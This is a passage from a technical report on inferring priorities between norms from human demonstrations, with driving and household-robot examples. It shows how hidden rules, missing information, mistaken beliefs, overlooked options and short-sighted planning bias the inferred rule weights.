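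Medical statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which has the same form as the choice formula. *Making apples from oranges* explains that leaving out a factor that affects the outcome changes the estimated effect even without confounding. Suppose that hidden considerations favored crossing by 3 in half of the encounters and staying in lane by 3 in the other half. Although these considerations average to zero, the driver would cross 99% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second. From the overall rate of 63%, the learner would infer a difference of 0.54 instead of 2.

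The learner also gets the clearance weight wrong, although the hidden rule has nothing to do with clearance. Suppose half the roads are busy and the learner also watches encounters in which crossing takes two steps. The driver crosses in 50% of these on empty roads and almost never on busy ones, where the penalty for crossing is now 10, so the average is 25%. Solving for the two weights as before gives about 1.7 for clearance and 1.4 for the line, instead of 4 and 2.

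This learner ranks the two rules correctly, but its planner now crosses the line on every road. On busy roads it makes an oncoming driver brake every time, whereas the demonstrating driver did so in 27% of encounters. No pair of weights gives the right choice on both kinds of road, because clearance must weigh more on empty roads and the line must weigh more on busy ones.

### Missing information and missing goals in experiments

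A learner that has the right rules but no record of the traffic is in the same position. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly. The data are equally consistent with doctors who make no mistakes. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues put more trust in the doctors.

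Their experiments show that missing information does the most damage where the expert's choice depends on it. In three simulated navigation tasks, they hid from the learner the fact that determined which way the expert would turn. The standard method predicted only 59–68% of the expert's moves at the turning points, but nearly all of them elsewhere. In hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it matched 63% of treatment decisions with all the recorded features and 55% with only the time. Norm conflicts resemble the turning points because a missing rule that hardly matters elsewhere can determine what the demonstrator does in a conflict.

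In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, to shorten its title, a hidden goal misled a robot in just the way the derivation predicts.

The full study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The experimenters told them to keep the cup away from their bodies. But the robot's model included only three goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop.

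From one starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies took paths that also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. When other people kept the cup away from their bodies on a path that ignored the laptop, the robot had little confidence in any goal. The robot measured its confidence by estimating β, so it could not use this estimate to detect an unlisted goal when the person's path also fit a listed one.

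Behavior that follows one rule can also look, by accident, like behavior that follows another. In another part of the study, people pushed the robot's arm to keep the cup upright, a goal missing from the robot's model. Their pushes also changed the cup's height, and a learner with a fixed β interpreted this as a preference about distance from the table.

### Comparing a list of rules with human judgments

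Nobody has a complete list of the rules that real drivers follow, so researchers have compared formal rules with people's judgments. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) recruited 65 annotators with experience of driving in North America. The annotators watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car handles the same traffic situation in two ways, and picked the more reasonable one. The dataset covers 92 scenarios and 1,682 pairs.

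The annotators chose between videos instead of demonstrating driving themselves. This removes one source of error, because the learner knows exactly which options each annotator compared. But Helou and colleagues note that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation. The scenarios also contain no bicycles.

One of the models Helou and colleagues fitted is equivalent to the weight-fitting learner. It applies logistic regression to the differences between two videos' violation scores on 14 rules, which amounts to the choice formula with β absorbed into the weights. In scenarios held out from training, it agreed with the crowd's preference on 79.1% of pairs. Combined with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it left unordered, a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data reached 78.4%. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

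In one pair, 29 of 34 annotators preferred a collision with a vehicle to a collision with a pedestrian, but the logistic regression's fitted weights ranked the pedestrian collision as preferable. Collisions were relatively uncommon in the dataset, and those with pedestrians tended to occur together with violations of the pedestrian clearance rules. This overlap may have contributed to the mistake, because when two rules are usually broken together, the data determine their combined weight much better than the weight of either one.

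Chang and colleagues tested the rules of their ScenicRules benchmark on the same dataset. They grouped the rules and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules first and rules about keeping to the road second. This ranking agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. They attribute much of the remaining gap to differences between people, since the median annotator's agreement was only about 84%.

Helou and colleagues' expert rulebook got about 13% wrong of the 763 pairs where more than 90% of annotators chose the same video. Differences between people can't explain these errors, because nearly everyone agreed, so missing or badly written rules are a more likely cause. When Helou and colleagues looked through the data, they found that their list lacked rules about comfort and about yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks.

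Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate ranking to each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.1% when only neighboring groups could swap places and to 86.0% when any two could. Some of this rise probably comes from fitting noise and would have appeared even if people's priorities were the same in every scenario, because Chang and colleagues appear to have fitted and scored each ranking on the same pairs. Each scenario had an average of 18 pairs, and the four groups below the safety-critical group, which was fixed at the top, could be ordered in 24 ways.

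### Why the pedestrian ranking flipped

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking puts keeping a safe distance above behaving predictably, so the car should swerve or change lanes. But most annotators preferred it to stay on course, so the ranking fitted to this scenario puts the group of rules about predictable behavior above the group that includes keeping a safe distance.

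Chang and colleagues suspect that judgments of responsibility explain the flip, because the pedestrians closed the gap. On this reading, people hold a rule against driving too close to someone, and a car that keeps to its course hasn't broken it. The learner's rule depends only on distance, so the learner counts a violation that the annotators didn't and ranks clearance lower to compensate.

Rules can take responsibility into account. Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook under which a car hits an object in its own lane rather than provoke an accident that would be its fault. If ScenicRules distinguished violations the car causes from those others cause, the default ranking might have given the right answer in the pedestrian scenario without any flip.

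Responsibility isn't the only possible explanation. Helou and colleagues describe a similar case in the same dataset, in which a car changes lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who is off the road. None of the 14 annotators preferred the lane change, which Helou and colleagues attribute to a clearance threshold that was too strict. A comfort rule would also count against sudden maneuvers, but Chang and colleagues had to leave it out because of limitations in the dataset. The annotators gave no reasons for their choices, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Helou and colleagues recommend asking annotators for comments in future datasets.

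### Rules the driver holds in a different form

The learner may choose the wrong distance for the clearance rule. Suppose it counts any pass under 1.5 meters as too close, while the driver considers 1 meter enough. On a road where staying in lane leaves 1.2 meters, the driver has no conflict to resolve. Staying in lane carries no penalty and crossing carries a penalty of 2, so the driver crosses in 12% of encounters.

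A driver who never had the clearance rule crosses the line at the same rate, so a learner that knows the line weight again infers a clearance weight of 0. But on a narrower road, where staying in the lane leaves only 0.8 meters of clearance, the driver with the 1-meter rule crosses the line 88% of the time, while a planner with a clearance weight of 0 stays in its lane and passes every cyclist at 0.8 meters.

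A rule with a single distance may also be the wrong kind. In another comparison from *The Reasonable Crowd*, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that broke the clearance rule by more, as measured by the rule's formula, to a much faster car that broke it by less. The rule already required more distance at higher speeds, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance should increase more steeply with speed.

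Chang and colleagues tested how much the wording of a rule matters by replacing the original definitions with alternatives and comparing the results.

| Change to the rules | Agreement with the crowd | Preferences that changed | Comparisons with a different deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Classify nearby vehicles by the direction the car is pointing, not by its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
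| Require only the car's center to be on the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

The new way of classifying nearby vehicles barely changed agreement (the two rates were 81.0% and 81.6%), but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 comparisons, about 15% of the dataset. A vehicle that counts as ahead under one definition may count as to the left under the other, so a different clearance rule applies. Someone using these comparisons to work out which rule people care about would reach different conclusions under the two definitions, and the agreement rates give little reason to choose between them.

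Sometimes the problem is the form of the ranking. In one comparison, a car either passes very close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts' rulebook ranks the correct-side rule higher, so it favors the close pass, but all 14 annotators preferred the other option. Weights could represent this judgment if they were close enough together. Helou and colleagues suggest keeping the ranking but ignoring violations of a higher rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

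Loosening the rule everywhere may not solve the problem. Requiring only the car's center to be on the correct side excuses many small violations, and it lowered agreement by two percentage points in Chang and colleagues' test.

### Rules with exceptions

German traffic regulations generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in certain situations, such as when something blocks the lane. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained simulated cars to use this exception. When a car approaches an obstacle, the penalties for leaving the lane or the road fall to a tenth of their usual size, while the penalty for a collision stays the same.

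If a learner's list includes a rule but omits its exception, the learner will infer too low a weight for that rule. Suppose the driver in the running example treats a slow cyclist as blocking the lane, which cuts the line weight from 2 to 0.2. The penalty for crossing is then 0.2, compared with 4 for a close pass, and the driver crosses 98% of the time. A learner that knows the clearance weight infers a line weight of 0.2 and applies it everywhere. Its planner will cross solid lines to avoid breaking almost any other rule, even where the driver would give the line a weight of 2.

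A hidden rule and a hidden exception can therefore bias the same inferred weight in opposite directions. The oncoming traffic raised the inferred line weight to 5, and the exception lowers it to 0.2. In a dataset with both, the errors could partly cancel, leaving a weight that looks plausible but is wrong on nearly every road.

Bogdoll and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the exception themselves and telling the simulated car when an obstacle was ahead. A learner that only watches drivers has to work out both that an exception exists and when it applies. The exception it learns may also differ from the one in the law, since drivers can make exceptions that the regulations don't.

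### A changing ranking or a missing rule?

A learner that records the traffic could fit a separate ranking to each kind of road. In the running example, it would rank clearance above the line on empty roads and the line above clearance on busy ones. Each ranking would correctly predict the driver's choices on its kind of road. But the driver's weights are 4, 2 and 3 on every road, and only the set of rules at stake changes.

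The separate rankings and the hidden rule make different predictions in other situations. If an oncoming car is so far away that it won't have to brake, the hidden rule doesn't apply and the driver crosses 88% of the time. A learner using its busy-road ranking would predict 27%, because there is traffic. The hidden rule also explains why the driver waits for a gap at a side road, where there are no cyclists to clear or solid lines to cross. A learner that fits 92 rankings to 92 scenarios also has no way to choose which ranking to use in the next one.

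Chang and colleagues regard priorities as dependent on context, but their two examples can also be described with fixed priorities. In their first example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. The crew is trying to save a patient, which would matter more than keeping to the correct side in any vehicle. In the second, they say a car with weak brakes needs to give more priority to its distance from others. Weak brakes raise the risk of collision at any given distance, but avoiding collisions is as important as it was before.

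Such a redescription calls for care because it is nearly always possible. A learner that can add a new rule or a new ranking for every reversal can explain any behavior. A missing rule is the better explanation if it also predicts what people do in situations that weren't used to find it. By this standard, the responsibility explanation for the pedestrian scenario is still a hypothesis, since Chang and colleagues proposed it after seeing the flip and haven't yet tested it on other scenarios.

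Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes how much a feature of the situation matters without changing the underlying preference. A kitchen robot can pass over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one, and its owner values safety over efficiency in both cases. Their method first learns how context affects the importance of each feature separately, such as how the stove's heat affects the importance of distance from it. It then learns how people trade the adjusted features off against each other.

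With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave the simulated users preferences with exactly this structure, in which context adjusts the features but the trade-offs between them stay fixed. The result therefore shows how much a learner gains if people's preferences work this way, but not whether they do. In a separate study, 12 real participants taught the method their own contextual preferences, which differed from person to person.

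The violation cost contains only the product of a rule's weight and how much a situation counts as breaking the rule, so choices alone can't separate a change in one from a change in the other. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore also show people two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, regardless of which situation they prefer overall.

The same question could help with the pedestrian scenario. Annotators could compare a car that stays on course while pedestrians walk up to it with a car that drives up to pedestrians, and choose the one that better respects the clearance rule. If they considered the first car fully compliant, the rule's definition would need to change, but the ranking could stay the same. If they thought both cars broke the rule equally but still wanted the first one to stay on course, that would be evidence that the priority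 of clearance depends on the situation or that another rule is missing.

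## Demonstrators who believe different things about the world

Even with a complete and correctly worded list of rules, an observer can still infer the wrong weights. In the example of the driver and the cyclist, the driver knows which rule each maneuver breaks. But most serious harms are only possible results of an action, so a planner multiplies the weight of a rule by the probability of breaking it. A person has to use their own estimate of that probability, which an observer can't see.

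### Weight times believed probability

Suppose an action breaks a rule for one time step with probability p. Its expected violation cost is p × w, where w is the rule's weight. The choice formula contains p and w only as this product. So a learner that assumes a different probability p′ can still predict every such choice correctly by giving the rule the weight

w′ = w × p / p′.

The broken glass in Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-robot example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose someone else clears the glass away after one step, so that the choice covers only that step. Vacuuming it up still carries a penalty of 200. Leaving it carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × p, where 1 is the weight of the cleaning norm, 40,000 is the weight of protecting humans, and p is the chance that the human walks in during that step.

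The robot used the true p of 0.125 and vacuumed. A demonstrator with the same weights who believes that p is 0.004 calculates a penalty of 161 for leaving the glass, which is less than 200, so they leave it. A learner that assumes they know the true probability concludes that 1 + 0.125w is at most 200, and therefore that the weight of protecting humans is at most 1,592, which is about 25 times too low.

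More data makes the estimate worse. Suppose the learner also watches cases where vacuuming would break less important rules, and finds that the demonstrator starts to vacuum once the penalty for doing so drops below 161. The learner then solves 1 + 0.125w = 161 and gets a weight of 1,280. This is too low by a factor of 31, which is the true probability divided by the believed one. If the demonstrator had believed 0.0005, the estimate would have been 160, which is less than the 200 for damage to the robot, so the ranking of the two norms would have reversed.

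All the demonstrators in the table below leave the glass, and they would do so equally often at any value of β.

| Weight of protecting humans | Believed chance that the human walks in | Believed cost of leaving the glass | What they would do if they learned that the chance is 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.004 | 161 | Vacuum (leaving would cost 5,001) |
| 8,000 | 0.02 | 161 | Vacuum (leaving would cost 1,001) |
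| 1,280 | 0.125 | 161 | Leave it (161) |
| 160 | 1 | 161 | Leave it (21) |

A robot that combines the inferred weight of 1,280 with the correct probability also leaves the glass. The demonstrator in the first row would have strongly objected to this policy, because the human walks in while the glass is still there one time in eight.

### An old problem in decision theory

Economists who try to measure beliefs also have difficulty separating probability from utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who believes her paralyzed husband has a 10% chance of recovery. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it were worth twice as much, she would bet on his recovery like someone who valued money equally either way and put the chance at 18%. An earlier version, *Identification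 of misreported beliefs* (2021), states more generally that one can replace her belief with any other probability between 0 and 1, rescale her utilities to match, and describe exactly the same preferences.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices, acknowledged the difficulty, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (quoted in Tsakas).

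Equivalent pairs of weight and probability predict a person's choices equally well, so some theorists have replied that the ambiguity isn't a problem. For the glass, a weight of 1,280 with a probability of 0.125 does predict everything the demonstrator does. But a learned weight is meant to be used in other situations, with other probabilities. Suppose the human is already stepping into the room, so everyone agrees that p is 1, and clearing the mess would now take ten steps of damage, with a total penalty of about 2,000. A demonstrator with a weight of 40,000 clears it, while a planner with a weight of 1,280 lets the human get hurt.

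The learner has more unknowns to infer when choices unfold over many steps. In a world with two states and two actions, behavior supplies only two numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. From these, the learner has to infer four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually handle this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The learner in the glass example made the same assumption.

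A learner can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Similarly, a learner that already knew the weight of 40,000 could infer from the untouched glass that the demonstrator put the chance of someone walking in below 0.5%. A learner inferring norm priorities has no such known reward, because the weights are what it is trying to find.

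### Mistakes about how the world works

In an essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe that the drug works, or may have picked up the wrong pill. They may instead want the side effects, in which case the learner has left out a goal and no belief is at fault. One could add that the person may never have heard of a better drug. The false belief, the mix-up and the ignorance of alternatives all make a learner misjudge what the person wants, but in different ways.

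The demonstrator who puts the chance of an injury at 0.004 has a false belief about how the world works. Drivers often have false beliefs of this kind about their own control. Suppose a driver thinks that one in 10,000 of their close passes would touch the cyclist, when the true figure is one in 1,000. A learner that uses the true figure infers only a tenth of the weight the driver actually gives the rule against hitting cyclists. Such overconfidence is probably widespread, since most drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey considered themselves safer than others. A nervous driver who overestimates the risk appears to care more about cyclists than they do.

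*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, 2018) points out that most models of imperfect behavior attribute it to random noise or a known bias. But an action that works badly may be close to the best one given what the person believes about how their actions affect the world. Adjusting β doesn't help here any more than it did with forgetting. Even at β = 0, a learner given the correct weight of 40,000 would expect the demonstrator to leave the glass only half the time. Reddy instead estimates the person's beliefs from their actions. This method predicted intentions more accurately in simulations and in a study with 12 participants.

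### Different information about the present

A demonstrator can understand how the world works and still not know its current state. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew will infer that they wanted a walk.

Traffic recordings invite this mistake because drivers and sensors perceive different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a honk that a car without microphones doesn't record and a vehicle that the car's sensors detect in the driver's blind spot. In a silent recording, a driver who hears a honk and pulls in close to a cyclist seems to have given up clearance for no reason. A driver who cuts off a motorcycle in their blind spot seems not to care about motorcyclists.

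Grislain and colleagues tested how such differences affect a program that copies human drivers. They trained it on 152,808 recorded traffic scenarios and restricted what it could perceive, for example to a cone reaching 4 meters ahead. The program collided with something in 22.2% of test scenarios when it had the full recording and in 25.2% when it had only the cone. It didn't learn to compensate by driving more cautiously, because the human drivers it copied could see farther and didn't need that extra caution.

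The effect is smaller and less regular than one might expect from such a severe restriction. The program left the road in 5.7% of scenarios with a circular view of 6 meters, compared with 7.8% with the full recording. Adding a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road reduced collisions to 21.2% even with the full recording. Grislain and colleagues attribute this partly to the remaining gap between human senses and sensors, but penalizing collisions in training would usually reduce them even without such a gap.

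A copying program with poor vision imitates actions that don't suit what it can see. A learner that infers weights makes its mistake earlier, when it calculates how bad each option would have been for the driver, and the error persists even in situations where everyone can see everything.

Perception can be inaccurate even when nothing blocks the view. Pedestrians are more willing to step out in front of a fast car than a slow one that would reach them in the same time. A learner that assumes they know the arrival times exactly would infer that they care less about being hit when the car is faster. Researchers have called the behavior a bias in judging time. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, had a simulated pedestrian with noisy vision learn when to cross by trial and error, and it developed the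 same behavior. They compared its choices with those of 20 people in virtual reality, who faced cars approaching at 25 or 50 km/h.

On this account, the habit is a sensible response to what people can see. But Wang and colleagues also gave their pedestrian a dislike of objects that grow quickly in view. A faster car with the same arrival time is farther away, so it grows more slowly at first and causes less of this discomfort. The learner again has to work out how much of the behavior comes from what people perceive and how much from what they want. People who act in stages provide more evidence, because they may look again before committing themselves. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) report that they could separate the two in tasks of this kind.

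### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

The learner may also be the one with the false belief. Suppose the 0.125 chance of someone walking in applies only while the human is at home, and the demonstrator has just heard the front door close. They are 96.8% sure that the human has gone out, so they put the chance at 0.032 × 0.125 = 0.004. The learner has no record of the door closing, so it uses 0.125 and infers the same weight of 1,280 as before, though this time the demonstrator's belief was well founded.

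The behavior is identical in the two cases, but the remedies differ. If the demonstrator was wrong about the probability, a robot should adopt the demonstrator's weight of 40,000 and keep its own probability of 0.125. If the learner was wrong, using those same two numbers makes the robot damage itself to protect someone who isn't there.

Developers of self-driving cars often create this situation on purpose. They train a program to drive from camera images by copying a simulated expert that has access to everything in the simulation. The expert brakes for pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, so in the camera images it seems to stop for no reason. A weight-fitting learner would conclude that the expert gives little weight to making progress.

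In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited the expert's knowledge to bring it closer to what the program copying it could see. They made the expert ignore road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave larger margins around oncoming cars when turning. The expert drove as well as before, and the program that copied it improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of 36 long routes, scored by the share of the route completed and the number of infractions. On a benchmark of short routes, the program improved only from 83.6 to 84.9. The changes also made the expert more cautious, so some of the improvement may have come from that caution rather than from the closer match in what the two could see.

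Nobody can remove knowledge from human demonstrators like this. A learner can only try to record more of what they knew, or allow that a strange choice may have had a good reason.

### Options the demonstrator didn't consider

A choice shows what someone prioritizes only when compared with the options they turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger pack next to it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

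The vacuum robot's last scenario is a similar case with norms. Warning the human and leaving the glass carries a penalty of 103.96, nearly all of it because the room stays dirty. Suppose a demonstrator with the robot's weights doesn't realize that they can warn the human. They see only two options, leaving the glass or vacuuming it up, and they vacuum it up, for a penalty of 200. A learner that wrongly assumes they rejected the warning will misjudge one of the weights. If it is given the other weights, it infers that damage to the robot weighs at most 104, about half the true value. If it is instead given the damage weight of 200, it infers that interrupting someone weighs at least 126, when the true weight is 5.

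Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by comparing the list of options the human had in mind with the list the robot assumes they had. They leave out cases where the human picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot would detect those at once. Each class name has a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option on either list is on both, and B if it is only on the robot's. The number is 1 if the robot's list is only part of the human's, 2 if it contains all of the human's and more, and 3 if the lists overlap but each has options the other lacks. B1 can't occur, because every option on the robot's list would also be on the human's.

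They tested the five classes in simulated grids where an agent walks to a goal and may cross lava. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of lists. The simulated human demonstrated the best path on their own list, and the robot inferred the human's goals from that path and acted on them. The table gives the average regret, which is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the human's real options. A negative number means the robot without that knowledge did better.

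| Class | Best option | Robot's list compared with the human's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On both lists | Lacks some of the human's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | On both lists | Contains extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | On both lists | Lacks some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the robot's | Contains extra options | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only on the robot's | Lacks some and adds others | 2.06 |

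Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors in A1 and A2 cancel exactly on average. If the human would choose the same thing from either list, exchanging the lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when each exchange is as likely as its reverse. A particular robot can still incur a loss, but a wrong list does little systematic harm as long as the human found the best option.

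B3 is occasionally far worse. The typical trial had no regret, but the worst reached 24.7. High regret occurs when the human chooses the better of two bad options and the robot's list omits the worse one. In one example, the human considered only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and several shorter ones with even less lava, so the robot inferred that the human preferred a long path with as much lava as possible.

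A driver can give the same impression. Suppose the weights are still 4 for clearance and 2 for the line, and a driver sees only two ways past a group of cyclists. Passing too close for two steps carries a penalty of 8, and crossing the line for three steps carries a penalty of 6, so the driver will probably cross. The learner overlooks the close pass but thinks the driver could also have crossed for only one step, or waited and broken no rule. At β = 1, the true line weight of 2 gives the driver's choice a probability of only 0.2%, while a weight of zero raises it to a third. A negative weight, which would mean the driver enjoys crossing lines, isn't allowed, so the learner's best estimate is zero.

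Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But when people overlook good options, a long list produces B2, as with the peanuts and the warning. Random lists, which Freedman and colleagues call unrealistic, don't show how often this happens. In a single test with a more lifelike bias, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also contained one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra path produced a regret of 0.67, about three times the B2 average.

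### When a careless belief reveals a low priority

The demonstrator who leaves the glass believes that nobody will walk in, but perhaps only because they never looked. In that case, correcting the learner's estimate back to 40,000 would credit the demonstrator with a concern for people's safety that they may not have.

The legal and ethical terms for this are recklessness and negligence. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions*, a framework for holding people responsible for risks to their health, defines a reckless person as someone who knows they are taking an unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person as someone who doesn't know but should have known. *Corrective Justice as A Principle of Criminal Law* interprets both as signs of an underdeveloped disposition to avoid harming others, which in this report's terms is a low weight on avoiding such harm.

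People judge some kinds of ignorance more harshly than others. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024), participants read stories such as one about Rose, who is hurrying to the dentist and parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities without checking. They judged characters who had chosen not to find out to be roughly as responsible as characters who knew. They were more lenient when the character had no chance to find out, had checked and received wrong information, or would have needed a lot of effort to check. The less a character seemed to care about finding out, the more responsible participants judged them to be (a correlation of −0.68 between care and responsibility).

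Calculations with a minimum-violation planner support the judgments that people made of others in these experiments, which could have been unfair. The demonstrator who is 96.8% sure that the human has gone out might be able to make certain by looking into the next room. With a weight of 40,000, they leave the glass if they don't look, at an expected cost of 161. If they look, they vacuum in the 3.2% of cases where the human is at home and otherwise leave the glass, for an expected cost of 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 1, or about 7.4. Looking therefore lowers their expected cost by about 154. It would make no difference to someone with a weight of 1,280, because they would leave the glass even if the human were at home.

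If the penalty for looking is 3, say because other rooms stay dirty in the meantime, then only a person with a weight below about 2,340 would skip it. If the penalty is 160, a person with a weight of 40,000 would skip it too, so the learner can't treat their ignorance as evidence of a low weight. Skipping the check is stronger evidence about a person's priorities when the penalty for looking is smaller.

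The argument applies only if the demonstrator had some doubt and thought of checking. A person who is certain that the house is empty gains nothing from looking, however much they care. But they may be certain because they were careless or because the belief is convenient. Someone who doesn't want to damage an expensive vacuum cleaner has a motive to believe that nobody will walk in, and in that case the belief depends partly on the weights. The demonstrator may also never have thought of the human, which is the kind of forgetting that made the driver with a clearance weight of 4 look like one with a weight of 1.7.

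A learner that records only the final choice can't distinguish these people. It has a better chance if it also records what they did beforehand, since a demonstrator who glances into the next room before leaving the glass has shown some concern for whoever might be there.

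## Demonstrators who look only a few steps ahead

A demonstrator can know every rule and every relevant fact and still not think through where an action leads. Suppose a driver on a two-lane highway is overtaking a long truck. There is a no-overtaking sign ahead, and cars must be in the right lane when they pass it. The driver can brake now and drop back behind the truck, which holds up the car behind for one time step and breaks a minor rule of weight 1. Or the driver can carry on, which breaks no rule now but leaves the car still beside the truck at the sign five steps later, breaking a major rule of weight 10.

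With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the later violation has a penalty of 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9.5, so a minimum-violation planner brakes. A driver with the same two weights who looks only a few steps ahead may not brake.

### Forms of short-sightedness

A planner usually values an action by adding its immediate cost to the discounted cost of what follows, and repeats this calculation to take in more and more of the future. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model short-sighted people by altering the calculation. They stop it after a few repetitions, lower the discount factor, or make the discount steep at first and shallow later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe each form by a function d(t), the share of its full size that a reward or cost keeps when it lies t steps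 away:

- With a fixed number of planning steps n, d(t) = 1 up to step n and 0 after that.
- With a low discount factor, d(t) = γ^t for some small γ.
- With hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

At γ = 0.6, each extra step of delay cuts the remaining penalty by 40%. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 2, the first step cuts it by two thirds, but the sixth cuts it by only 15%. The table shows the penalty each driver assigns to a violation of weight 10.

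| Steps until the violation | Plans three steps ahead | γ = 0.6 | Hyperbolic, k = 2 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 9.0 |

All three short-sighted drivers put the penalty below 1 and carry on when the sign is five steps away, but only the driver who plans three steps ahead still carries on when it is four steps away. The other two act differently from each other when the major rule weighs more. If it weighed 100 and the sign were ten steps away, the hyperbolic driver would count the penalty as 4.8 and brake, while the driver with γ = 0.6 would count it as 0.6 and carry on. The driver who plans three steps ahead would carry on no matter how much the rule weighed.

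The hyperbolic driver can also change their mind. One step before the decision, braking counts as 0.33 and the violation at the sign as 0.77, so the driver intends to brake. At the decision itself, braking counts as 1 and the violation as 0.91, so the driver doesn't brake. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting (d(t) = γ^t) is the only form that never produces such reversals.

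The driver's behavior depends on whether they foresee the reversal. Suppose that before pulling out, the driver could choose to stay behind the truck, which would break a rule of weight 0.5 against driving needlessly slowly. A driver whom Skalse and Abate would call "naive" expects to brake later, with a penalty of 0.33, so they pull out and then fail to brake. A "sophisticated" driver knows that they won't brake, so they compare 0.5 with the penalty of 0.77 for pulling out and not braking, and stay behind the truck. A "resolute" driver pulls out and then brakes as planned. All three drivers have the same weights and the same k.

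### What the learner concludes

If a learner assumes γ = 0.99 and observes the driver carrying on, it infers that 0.951 × w is at most 1, where w is the weight of the major rule, and therefore that w is at most 1.05.

If the learner has many such encounters and uses the choice formula with β = 1, it infers an exact weight instead of a limit. The driver with γ = 0.6 carries on 56% of the time, so the learner infers a weight of 0.82. The driver who plans three steps ahead carries on 73% of the time, so the learner infers a weight of 0. In both cases, it ranks the major rule below the minor one.

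In general, a learner that assumes 0.99 infers

w′ = w × d(t) / 0.99^t.

This error has the same form as the one from a mistaken probability, with the demonstrator's discount factor in place of their belief. A rule at stake now keeps its correct weight, while rules whose violations come later appear less important than they are. If the demonstrator has γ = 0.6 and the learner assumes 0.99, the inferred weight falls by about 39% with each step of delay. A rule ten times as important as the one at stake now would therefore appear less important than it if the violation were five steps away. The opposite mistake makes rules with later violations appear more important than they are. If the driver had γ = 0.99 and the learner assumed 0.6, the learner would infer from how often the driver braked that the same rule, five steps away, was 122 times as important as the one at stake now.

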